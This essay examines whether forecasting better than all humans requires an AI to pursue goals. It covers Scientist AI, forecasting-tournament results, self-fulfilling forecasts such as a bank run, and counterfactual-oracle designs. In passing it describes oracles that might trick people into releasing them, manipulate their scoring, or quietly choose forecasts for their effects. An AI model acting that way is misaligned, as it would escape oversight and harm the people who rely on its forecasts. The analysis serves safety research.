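The engineers start with one bit of uncertainty about which theory is right, and the last column shows how much each test would reduce it on average. Anyone can calculate this reduction from the predictor's four answers. The heat test is clearly better, and the engineers can run it without the predictor having planned anything.

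This arrangement still involves steering, because the engineers choose the heat test for what they expect to learn from it. The engineers, rather than the predictor, do the planning. The drawback is that they have to think of the tests before the predictor can compare them, and if they need stronger magnets halfway through, they have to notice that themselves. A machine with its own laboratory might think of better experiments and run them much faster.

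This means an agent could probably outforecast a pure predictor that is equally good at using evidence, but it doesn't follow that people could. As long as people share their results, the predictor has all their evidence and can beat them by using it better. The argument from experiments seems to imply that the best possible forecaster would steer, but not that every forecaster better than humans must.

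However, forecasting better than all humans depends on people sharing what they know with the system. A company that tested a new alloy last night knows something that no outside forecaster can, and so does a minister who has privately decided to resign. Intelligence can't fully make up for lacking that information, either in a pure predictor or in an agent that has no way to obtain it.

Reason makes a related objection, that the need for experiments shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather. In one respect this concedes too much, because if people could make the missing predictions themselves, the system would no longer be better than all humans on every subject. The objection is stronger if people supply the system with the experimental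 results.

### Choosing what to think about

The claim that thinking itself involves steering is harder to answer, because nobody can do a predictor's thinking for it without becoming the predictor.

Prediction doesn't logically require choices about what to think. Solomonoff induction, for example, includes every computable explanation of a sequence, so there is no need to choose which to consider first. But any real machine has to leave almost everything out, and it would forecast badly if it left out the wrong things. It could carry out the same fixed series of calculations for every question, but that would probably waste most of its computation on easy questions and do too little on hard ones.

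Whether directing a calculation counts as pursuing a goal depends on what the calculation is directed at. Suppose a program estimates the area of a lake by checking whether points on a map are wet or dry. It checks a few points far apart, finds that its estimate is most uncertain along the shoreline, and checks more points there. If it finds an inlet, it switches to checking points around the inlet. It chooses each step for its expected effect on the estimate, so Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that it steers.

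But if the owner planned to sell the lake by the acre and would welcome a high figure, the program would still give the same answer. By the test from the contaminated grain case, it is predicting and not pursuing a goal. It selects its intermediate steps for their effects, but it does not select its output that way.

If steering includes choosing what to calculate next, every good forecaster may steer. But steering in that sense gives much less reason to expect a forecaster to want something from the world.

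Yudkowsky and Soares could make a better version of the argument by saying that the lake program is too simple to be a fair comparison. It can only choose points on a map. A forecaster trying to understand a new disease would have to choose among lines of thought that nobody had listed for it, drop some of them and set itself smaller problems. That looks like a general ability to plan. If the system could also send emails or rent computers, it might use the same ability to find that acting on the outside world was the quickest way to get a good answer. Bostrom has much the same worry about powerful search.

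What the system can plan depends greatly on which steps it can take. One that can only rearrange its own calculations, and starts afresh with each question, has little opportunity to plan anything beyond those calculations. Its designers would still have to make sure that it chose its steps to answer accurately and not to get a particular answer accepted. The argument gives good reason to doubt that this would be easy, but it doesn't establish that superhuman forecasting makes it impossible.

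### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors think a system could forecast better than all humans without steering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, in which a world model produces theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

For example, suppose fish are dying in a lake. Given the records, the world model might put a probability of 0.6 on factory waste, 0.3 on warm water and 0.1 on a virus. Someone asks whether the deaths will continue next summer if the factory closes. Under the three theories the chances are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so the answer is

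0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.41.

A system that used only its most probable theory would have answered 0.1, with far too much confidence. A real system could never list every theory and add up the results, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the sum.

The design relies on the same fact about prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize. For given data and starting weights on the theories, only one probability is correct, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and his co-authors also want the system to have no memory that could carry a plan from one answer to the next. They argue that generating hypotheses and designing good experiments don't require human-like agency, and that predictions can be turned into experimental designs, much as in the battery example. People would decide whether to run the experiments.

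"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" acknowledges that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. This is a security problem for the system's owner, but it also suggests that the goal would come from outside the system.

A commenter on the online announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought this line between agents and non-agents was too sharp, because an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as somebody treated its classifications as moves. That is true, so a model can't be called safe just because its outputs are called predictions. But a classifier connected to a chessboard is a different system from the classifier alone, which doesn't win games.

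The same commenter made a more troubling point about the single correct answer. Several models of the world may fit all the data and still disagree about things nobody has checked. A very capable system could pick whichever model gave the answers it preferred, and people might never find out. Scientist AI is supposed to average over such models rather than pick one. But when the data fit them equally well, the average depends on the weight each model starts with, so the designers have to get those weights right. Another commenter replied that a system is much less likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards its outputs rather than their results.

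The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it has no forecasting results to compare with those of existing systems. The main later publication, the 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, narrows the proposal to the Predictor. That makes the design easier to analyze but doesn't establish whether such a system could forecast better than people.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best evidence on whether forecasting better than all humans requires steering comes from AI systems that nobody designed to be pure predictors. ForecastBench regularly tests AI systems on questions about future events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from forecasting sites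 and more often concern one-off events that call for judgment.

ForecastBench scores run from 0 to 100 percent, and an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi AI's system had passed the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results.

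Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its criticisms are fair. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, under time pressure and without working in teams, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

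When the organizers included current market prices with the questions, the language model GPT-4.5 mostly copied them. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Traders who had investigated the questions set those prices, so a good score on such questions is little evidence of what the model can predict alone.

Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined each group's answers into a team forecast.

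On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave 0.70 to what happened, the bots gave about 0.57. Wilson lists the averages so far:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
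|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual professionals still do well. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but had written a year earlier that AI couldn't match the best human forecasters.

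### What the leading systems do before they answer

Like Cassi AI's system, nearly all the leading systems search, and many do something like planning. Torchcast, whose entries led the early ForecastBench results, uses several AI agents to analyze a question, gather evidence and develop different views. The bot that won the spring Metaculus tournament ran several research processes in parallel and could take screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question.

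How much the extra forecasting software adds matters for the test case, and Alexander has given two rough estimates. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, he used a figure of nine months for the lead that systems with this software had over the plain models, though he noted that the figure was already old. By November, he put general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems. If that is right, ordinary progress in the models soon matches the accuracy gained from the extra software. The general-purpose models can often search and reason at length too, so the comparison doesn't isolate prediction.

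Metaculus runs a closer comparison by entering its own simple bots in forecasting tournaments. In each bot, a program searches the news, passes the results to a language model, and combines the model's five forecasts. The model never decides what to look up. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second out of 96 in the next one. By the spring of 2026, the best of them came only 18th out of 173. More elaborate systems have therefore pulled ahead, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, although the best simple bot still beat about nine-tenths of the field.

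Metaculus tested one model with eleven research setups, including one with no research. The model's forecasts were not clearly better with the news service Metaculus usually uses than with no research. The results were noisy, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Longer reasoning had a clearer effect. Metaculus entered two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer before answering scored higher in all eight pairs. If longer reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 256 times, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they faced the same questions. For GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. A model that reasons at length has to decide which considerations to pursue, so the result supports the claim that choosing what to think about helps a forecaster. It doesn't suggest that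 the models chose their forecasts based on what effects the forecasts would have.

These systems matched expert forecasters without a laboratory, by reading what other people had found out. That counts against the idea that a forecaster must gather its own evidence to reach the top human level, at least on the kinds of questions in these tournaments, such as elections, prices and company announcements over the next few months. Such questions rarely depend on an undiscovered scientific theory. A tournament about untested alloys or new drugs would be a much better test of the argument from experiments.

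Matching the best human forecasters also falls short of beating them on every question. Alexander points out that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. Past data is a poor guide to questions like this, which may be the ones where a new theory would help most.

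There may not be much room for improvement on some other questions. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses Brier's squared penalty to compare professional forecasters on Metaculus with someone who always answers 50 percent. Always answering 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.25 per question, and the professionals' penalty is 0.13 lower. Any forecaster could lower it by at most another 0.12, and some of that is due to chance, which intelligence can't remove. A machine that did no more than use published evidence slightly better than people do might already be close to the limit. If so, superhuman forecasting of politics would require much less new science, and much less steering, than the word "superhuman" suggests.

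### Whether goal pursuit is necessary in practice

The strongest evidence that a pure predictor can't forecast better than all humans would be a superhuman system whose accuracy collapsed when it could no longer choose its own research, even though people gave it the same documents. Nobody seems to have run this test at the superhuman level, because no system forecasts better than all humans on every subject. Ranking finished systems in tournaments can't settle the question either, because developers add search and planning whenever these help, whether or not they are necessary.

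Any practical superhuman forecaster would probably direct its own thinking to some extent. That is steering as Yudkowsky and Soares use the word, but it isn't goal pursuit in the sense that would exclude the test case. The argument that a predictor must pursue goals in that stronger sense depends on its having to act on the world to get evidence, and people or other machines could do that for it. So if superintelligence only means forecasting better than any human, it probably doesn't require goals in practice. I would be much less confident if it meant making the best forecasts any machine could make, since a machine free to run its own experiments would have an advantage that a pure predictor could never fully match.

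## Whether giving a forecast is already an action

Even if people run the experiments and a predictor only reads the results, people also read its forecasts and then do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Someone could therefore object that no useful system only predicts, because a forecast has no value unless people read it, and it then affects the world through what they do.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept part of this objection. They say that high cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency, and that AI may not need to be an agent to reach superhuman performance. But they also say that an oracle in a persistent world, where the effects of one answer carry over to the next question, is an agent whose actions are text. Even if its only goal were to minimize future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the future more predictable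 and, as Bostrom also warned, to get users to ask easier questions.

These statements are compatible if "agent" has two meanings. In Legg and Hutter's formal sense, an oracle is an agent because it has outputs. The warning about incentives also assumes that the oracle already has a goal. A system that doesn't choose its answers for their effects has no incentive to make the future more predictable. The objection therefore undermines the test case only if forecasting requires a system to choose answers that way, which is hardest to rule out when forecasts can make themselves true.

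### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a regulator asks the test case how likely a bank's depositors are to rush to withdraw their money this month, and publishes the answer. If the answer is 0.10, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.10. If the answer is 0.98, they panic and the chance is 0.98. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected logarithmic scores differ:

0.10 × ln(0.10) + 0.90 × ln(0.90) ≈ −0.325

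0.98 × ln(0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.02) ≈ −0.098

A system that chose its forecast to improve its score would answer 0.98 and cause the run, even if it had no aim of harming the bank. Nearly certain events are easier to predict than uncertain ones, and the forecast can make the run nearly certain.

Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after giving it. Both 0.10 and 0.98 are fixed points. The paper proves that under any strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one fixed point exists and some other forecast scores better than it.

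A second bank, with less excitable depositors, shows how. Suppose the chance of a run there is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the published forecast.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.667 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.667 |

Only the forecast of 0.50 is accurate once the regulator publishes it, yet both of the inaccurate forecasts score better. The paper develops scoring rules that reduce this problem for yes/no questions. They wouldn't protect the first bank, because the harmful forecast there is honest.

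Some questions have no accurate answer. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits if the published forecast of a bank run is above 0.50, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.05. Otherwise it does nothing, and the chance stays at 0.80. Every forecast up to 0.50 is then too low, and every higher one is too high. Neither the test case nor a human forecaster whose figures have the same effect can be right about this bank.

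### Having effects and choosing for effects

A system that answered 0.98 would have caused a bank run, but it might not have been trying to cause one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider. Tide tables likewise influence when thousands of boats leave harbor, but nobody thinks the tables decide anything. The regulator in the bank example clearly acts, since it could have kept the figure private or guaranteed the deposits first.

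Still, when two answers are equally accurate, something has to determine which one the system gives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. But the system need not have a preference between them. Suppose it starts with a provisional forecast, works out the chance of a run if the regulator published that forecast, adopts that chance as its new forecast, and repeats until the number stops changing. If depositors panic at any figure above 0.50, a first guess of 0.30 leads to a final forecast of 0.10, and a first guess of 0.60 leads to 0.98. What happens to the bank depends on the first guess, even though the system never compares a calm month with a panic.

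The difference wouldn't help the depositors, and a regulator should worry about such a system whatever it is called. But the difference matters for the definition, and an experiment could detect it. The experiment would leave the effect of publishing 0.10 unchanged but make depositors calmer about high figures, so that the other accurate forecast is 0.60 instead of 0.98. The expected score for 0.60 is about −0.673, which is worse than the −0.325 for 0.10. A system that chooses the forecast with the best expected score would now switch from the high forecast to the low one, while a system that settles from a first guess would stay on whichever side it started.

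### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to make sure that a system can't gain anything from the effects of its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle maximizes its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would earn the highest reward by tricking people into releasing it.

A "counterfactual oracle" can earn a reward for accuracy only when its answer has influenced nobody. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Its best policy is therefore to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

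Suppose the device hides one answer in a hundred, and the first bank's chance of a run is 0.10 when depositors see no forecast. The expected score in the hidden cases is −0.325 for an answer of 0.10 and −3.523 for an answer of 0.98. In the other 99 cases, the reward is zero whatever the oracle answers. The oracle should therefore answer 0.10, and depositors stay calm when they read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a causal diagram in which the state of the actual world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

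The design also helps with warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. The counterfactual question has an accurate answer for the bank that the government might rescue, even though the ordinary question had none. The oracle can answer 0.80, the chance of a run if nobody hears the warning. The government then guarantees the deposits, and the run probably never happens.

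A prediction made as if no one will read it can be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was public, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The only public prediction that would have come true was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

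This is a problem for the test case, which has to forecast better than any human. An analyst who read the oracle's prediction of 6 and knew how investors react could forecast 7.8 and be more accurate. A counterfactual oracle could still be the best forecaster of what would happen if nobody read its answers, but when its forecasts affect the outcome, that differs from what will actually happen.

The remedy has other limits. People have to be able to check the outcome when the answer is hidden, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will try the treatment in those cases. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after the device hides the first one's answer. Otherwise the first oracle might predict a world in which everyone reads the second oracle's forecast, which makes a self-fulfilling prophecy possible again. Finally, the oracle must not be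 able to manipulate the automatic scoring system.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a simpler version, which puts the condition in the question by asking how likely an event is, assuming that someone immediately deletes the answer. This fits a pure predictor better, because it needs no rewards after training. However, the assumption might contradict what the system has learned. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero, and no answer is wrong. Any hidden preference could then determine the answer without making the system less accurate.

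Restricting the system to short answers doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a second design that can only choose from a list of answers too short to persuade anyone to release it. But a probability with two decimal places is about as short as a useful answer can be, and it was enough to start the bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this design does worst on questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

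### Three tests of agency

The first test is whether the system has the three properties that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires for agency: intelligence, means of acting, and goal-directedness. The test case is highly intelligent but has very few means of acting, since it can only return a number. The paper defines the third property, goal-directedness, as preferring one outcome in the environment to another when all else is equal. According to the paper, a classifier trained on the logarithmic score has no such preference, but one that gives twice as much weight to one class does.

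By this criterion, the test case is not an agent, as long as nothing in it favors panic over calm or the reverse. The weighted classifier is a less convincing example. If the true chance of a run is 0.10 and developers count runs double in training, the best-scoring report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. The system will exaggerate the danger whether or not anyone reads the figure, so the exaggeration seems more like miscalibration than a preference for bank runs.

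Kenton and colleagues offer a test for agency that doesn't require identifying a preference first. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock in the pipe would not adapt, so it fails the test. Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right nine times in ten. The mouse goes where it intends three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way, so heading right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times in four, heading left would work better, and a mouse that learned of the change would switch.

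Whether the system in the test case is an agent depends on the question. When it forecasts last week's grain shipment, it is not an agent, because its forecast stays the same whatever the port authority plans to do with it. Its forecast for the second bank depends on how depositors respond to it. If they became less sensitive, so that the chance of a run was 0.2 plus only 0.2 times the forecast, the accurate answer would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. A system that tracked this would be adapting to a change in its own influence, which seems to make it an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. A counterfactual oracle would answer 0.20 both times, so it would not be an agent.

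Counting the accurate forecaster as an agent seems wrong if agency means pursuing a goal. It adapts because its influence is part of the evidence about the bank, not because it prefers any result. Kenton and colleagues could reply that its goal is accuracy. They treat one common component of AI systems, which only predicts how much reward each action will earn, as a decision-maker whose goal is to keep its prediction error small. They also say the answer can depend on whether the system is considered together with the process that created it. By their definition, a trained system that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the system together with its training is. On that view, the test case and its training process together pursue accuracy, much as a thermostat and its designers together pursue a comfortable room.

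The third test compares describing a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which pursues some goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable the system's behavior is under each description, then use Bayes' rule to update from even odds. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing colored balloons. The odds favored a device by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles, and an agent by more than 900 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

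The test doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues note that one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. The test case would probably end up near the borderline, where Orseau and colleagues also place the thermostat. "It wants a good score" is a short description that might make the test case look like an agent, but "it reports the probability given the evidence" is about equally short and fits most of its answers equally well.

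Questions like the one about the first bank could show which description fits the system. Suppose an observer asks ten of them, each with two accurate answers. Under the agent description, the system will give the better-scoring answer 95 percent of the time, and under the device description it will do so half the time. If the system gives the better-scoring answer all ten times, the result favors the agent description by (0.95/0.5)^10, or about 610 to one. If it does so only five times, the result favors the device description by about 4,000 to one.

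The second and third tests can make different mistakes. The forecaster that settles from a first guess might happen to always start high. If the high answer also scored better every time, the third test would wrongly classify the forecaster as an agent. Kenton and colleagues object to the third test for a similar reason. It considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent. Changing the effects of the forecasts, as in the experiment with the calmer depositors, would show that the high answers were accidental. But a test that counts any change in the answers as agency will wrongly include forecasters that merely keep track of their own influence. To detect goal pursuit, the experimenter has to check whether the system moves from one accurate answer to another when the changed effects make the second more rewarding.

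Some of the disagreement disappears if one asks which goal the system is supposed to have. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) defines a measure relative to a stated goal, based on how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues that goal. The test case would probably score high for the goal of accuracy and close to zero for keeping banks solvent. The second result is the important one for most purposes, because a system that pursues accuracy only in the sense that its answers are accurate has no reason to start a panic.

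### Looking inside the system

All of these results except the first depend on behavior, but Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals. A system that gives a probability of 0.19 that the grain is contaminated may have the goal of saving the grain, or it may just believe that the probability is 0.19.

The 2026 conference paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilize them. In the test case, an experimenter might look for an internal pattern that represents calm banks, alter it, and see whether forecasts on unrelated questions are no longer biased toward calm. This search would be worthwhile even in a system with no memory between questions. *Superintelligent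 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of it, but the numbers that training sets inside a system also persist and could hold a goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether either approach can work, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behavior or internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations. The bank examples support part of the argument, since an observer who saw only one answer of 0.98 could not tell a score-seeking system from one with an unlucky first guess. But the two systems would respond differently once the depositors changed, regardless of who was observing them.

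## What separates accurate forecasts from good decisions

A predictor that has no preference between a calm month and a bank run can still be part of a system that has one. The usual way to build such a system is to add a planning loop, which searches the predictor's forecasts for the best action and carries it out. If the loop is simple, a few lines of code would turn the predictor into an agent, and a definition of superintelligence that excludes the predictor for lacking agency rests on a very small difference. But the loop needs a particular kind of forecast, and sometimes an enormous number of them.

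### The planning loop

For each action a, the loop calculates

Σ P(outcome | a) × value of the outcome

and then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a river authority can open a dam's gates now, open them on Friday or keep them shut. A flood would cost the town 100, and opening the gates wastes water worth 6 now or 2 on Friday.

| Action | Chance of a flood | Expected flood loss | Water wasted | Total loss |
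|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 0.02 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Open on Friday | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Keep shut | 0.30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The loop opens the gates now. The predictor supplied only the three chances of a flood, and a motor has to move the gates. Somebody else had to list the actions, and if nobody had thought of opening the gates now, the loop would have opened them on Friday. Somebody also had to decide how bad a flood is. If an enemy of the town valued a flood at plus 100, the loop would keep the gates shut, even with the same three forecasts.

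Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the same division of labor in robots, where a learned model makes the forecasts and the goal and the search for good actions come from outside the model. The robot usually carries out only the first action of its plan, looks at the result and plans again, which limits the damage from forecasting errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a smaller loop for Scientist AI, in which an agent suggests an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is below a threshold set by people.

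### Observing an action and imposing it

The expression P(outcome | a) can mean either the probability of the outcome when someone is observed to take action a, or the probability if the loop imposes a. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine doesn't.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose half of all patients with some disease have a severe case. Doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. For 1,000 patients, the records look like this:

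| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 recover (40%) | 30 of 100 recover (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All | 250 of 500 recover (50%) | 350 of 500 recover (70%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but treated patients recover less often overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. If doctors treated everyone, 40 percent of the severe half and 90 percent of the mild half would recover, which is 65 percent of all patients. If they treated no one, 55 percent would recover. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation for the difference between observing a treatment and assigning it. Here, P(recovery | treated), the recovery rate among patients who were treated, is 0.50, while P(recovery | do(treated)), the rate if everyone were treated, is 0.65.

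A predictor could be perfectly accurate about the first pair of figures, 50 and 70 percent, and provide no information about the second. Its forecasts would get the best possible score as long as doctors kept treating patients in the usual way. But a planning loop that used those forecasts would stop all treatment, because they put recovery without treatment at 70 percent. Only 55 percent of patients would then recover, compared with 60 percent under the doctors' usual practice.

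Recording each patient's severity helps, because anyone can then average the recovery rates over the severe and mild halves, as in the calculation above. But this works only if the severity came before the treatment. Suppose the records instead show how ill patients were a week after the doctors' decision, and the treatment makes many of them severely ill. The table could contain the same numbers, but 50 percent of patients would now recover if everyone were treated and 70 percent if no one were. The two cases call for opposite decisions, and even perfect predictions of the table would not show which decision was right.

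The problem gets worse when the predictor has learned from people who knew more than the loop does. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The predictor has learned from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the expert opens box 1, the correct forecast is that it certainly contains the prize. If a loop opens box 1 without knowing anything, the correct forecast is one half. A loop that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it will be sure of winning whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, call this a self-delusion. They show that it disappears if the system treats its own past actions as imposed and everything else as observed, but that requires knowing what causes what. (AIXI avoids this particular mistake because its predictor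 takes actions as inputs and doesn't try to predict them.)

This gap is narrower for the test case than for an ordinary predictor. In a randomized trial, how ill patients are doesn't affect who gets treated, so the observed and imposed figures are the same. People can score forecasts of trial results, so by definition the test case makes those forecasts better than anyone else. A doctor could ask what share of patients would recover in a trial of this treatment, and the answer should be close to 65 percent. But the doctor has to know to ask the question that way. For actions that nobody will assign at random, such as declaring war, people couldn't score the answers.

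### What competent agents must know

Several recent theorems connect prediction more closely with agency, but they don't necessarily show that a good enough predictor is an agent.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as which drug to give, and test it in many altered versions of its environment. They prove that an agent whose results stay close to the best possible in all of them must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a disease has two types. Drug B cures half of the patients with either type, and drug A cures 20 percent of those with type 2. An experimenter gradually raises the share of type 1 patients, and a good doctor switches from B to A when that share reaches one half. The two drugs must be equally good at that point, so 0.5 ×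 0.2 + 0.5 × x = 0.5, and the experimenter can infer from the doctor's choices that A cures 80 percent of type 1 patients.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Imagine a robot that must commit itself in advance to one of two goals: pushing a door a hundred times and having it stick at most k times, or pushing it a hundred times and having it stick more than k times. To choose well for every k, the robot has to know roughly how often the door sticks, and the k at which it switches reveals what it knows. If δ is the agent's maximum rate of failure relative to the best possible agent, and n is the number of sub-goals it can handle, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

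√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. With 10,001 sub-goals it falls to about 0.007.

The theorem has an exception for agents that only have to get the next step right. Such an agent needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Later papers have relaxed the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent only needs to do well on average over the test goals. The knowledge recovered this way covers what happens when someone imposes an action, but it doesn't in general cover what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

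All of these results show that anything able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model, much as anyone able to drive a taxi anywhere in London must know its streets. They don't show that anything with such a model can achieve those goals, since someone can know the streets without being able to drive. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model is present in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also describe planning as taking two inputs, a model and a goal.

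Another theorem by Richens and Everitt comes closest to a converse. It shows that a causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any stated set of values, so one model could serve the river authority and its enemy equally well. But someone still has to state the values and work out the decisions. A system can have the model without deriving any decisions from it, just as it can hold a set of axioms without deriving the theorems that follow from them.

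If anything, the theorems imply a larger difference between a predictor and an agent. A competent agent must know what happens when an action is imposed, and a predictor can score perfectly on the doctors' ordinary records without knowing this.

### Ten billion plans

Even with the right kind of forecast, the loop has to find a good action to test. The river authority had only three to compare, but a project with ten steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible plans. At one forecast a second, testing them all would take more than 300 years. At a million a second it would take less than three hours, but five more steps with ten options each would raise that to about 32 years.

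Those are only the plans that ignore events along the way. If one of two things can happen after each step, a plan that covers both cases requires 1,023 choices instead of ten, and the number of possible plans has 1,024 digits. Working backward from the last step avoids listing every plan but still requires considering trillions of possible histories. The classical theory of rational choice assumes that an agent can search such a space, which Levine calls a serious drawback of the theory.

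A long search can also turn an accurate predictor's rare errors into bad decisions. Suppose one forecast in a million is far too optimistic. This would hardly affect the predictor's average score, but among ten billion plans it would produce ten thousand badly overrated ones. A program that picks the plan with the highest forecast would very likely pick one of these.

Sometimes asking the predictor a different question makes most of the search unnecessary. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to forecast a chess player's chance of winning after each legal move. An outer program plays the move with the highest forecast. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so each choice takes only about thirty forecasts, yet the program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans.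 It doesn't need to look further ahead because each forecast already takes good later play into account.

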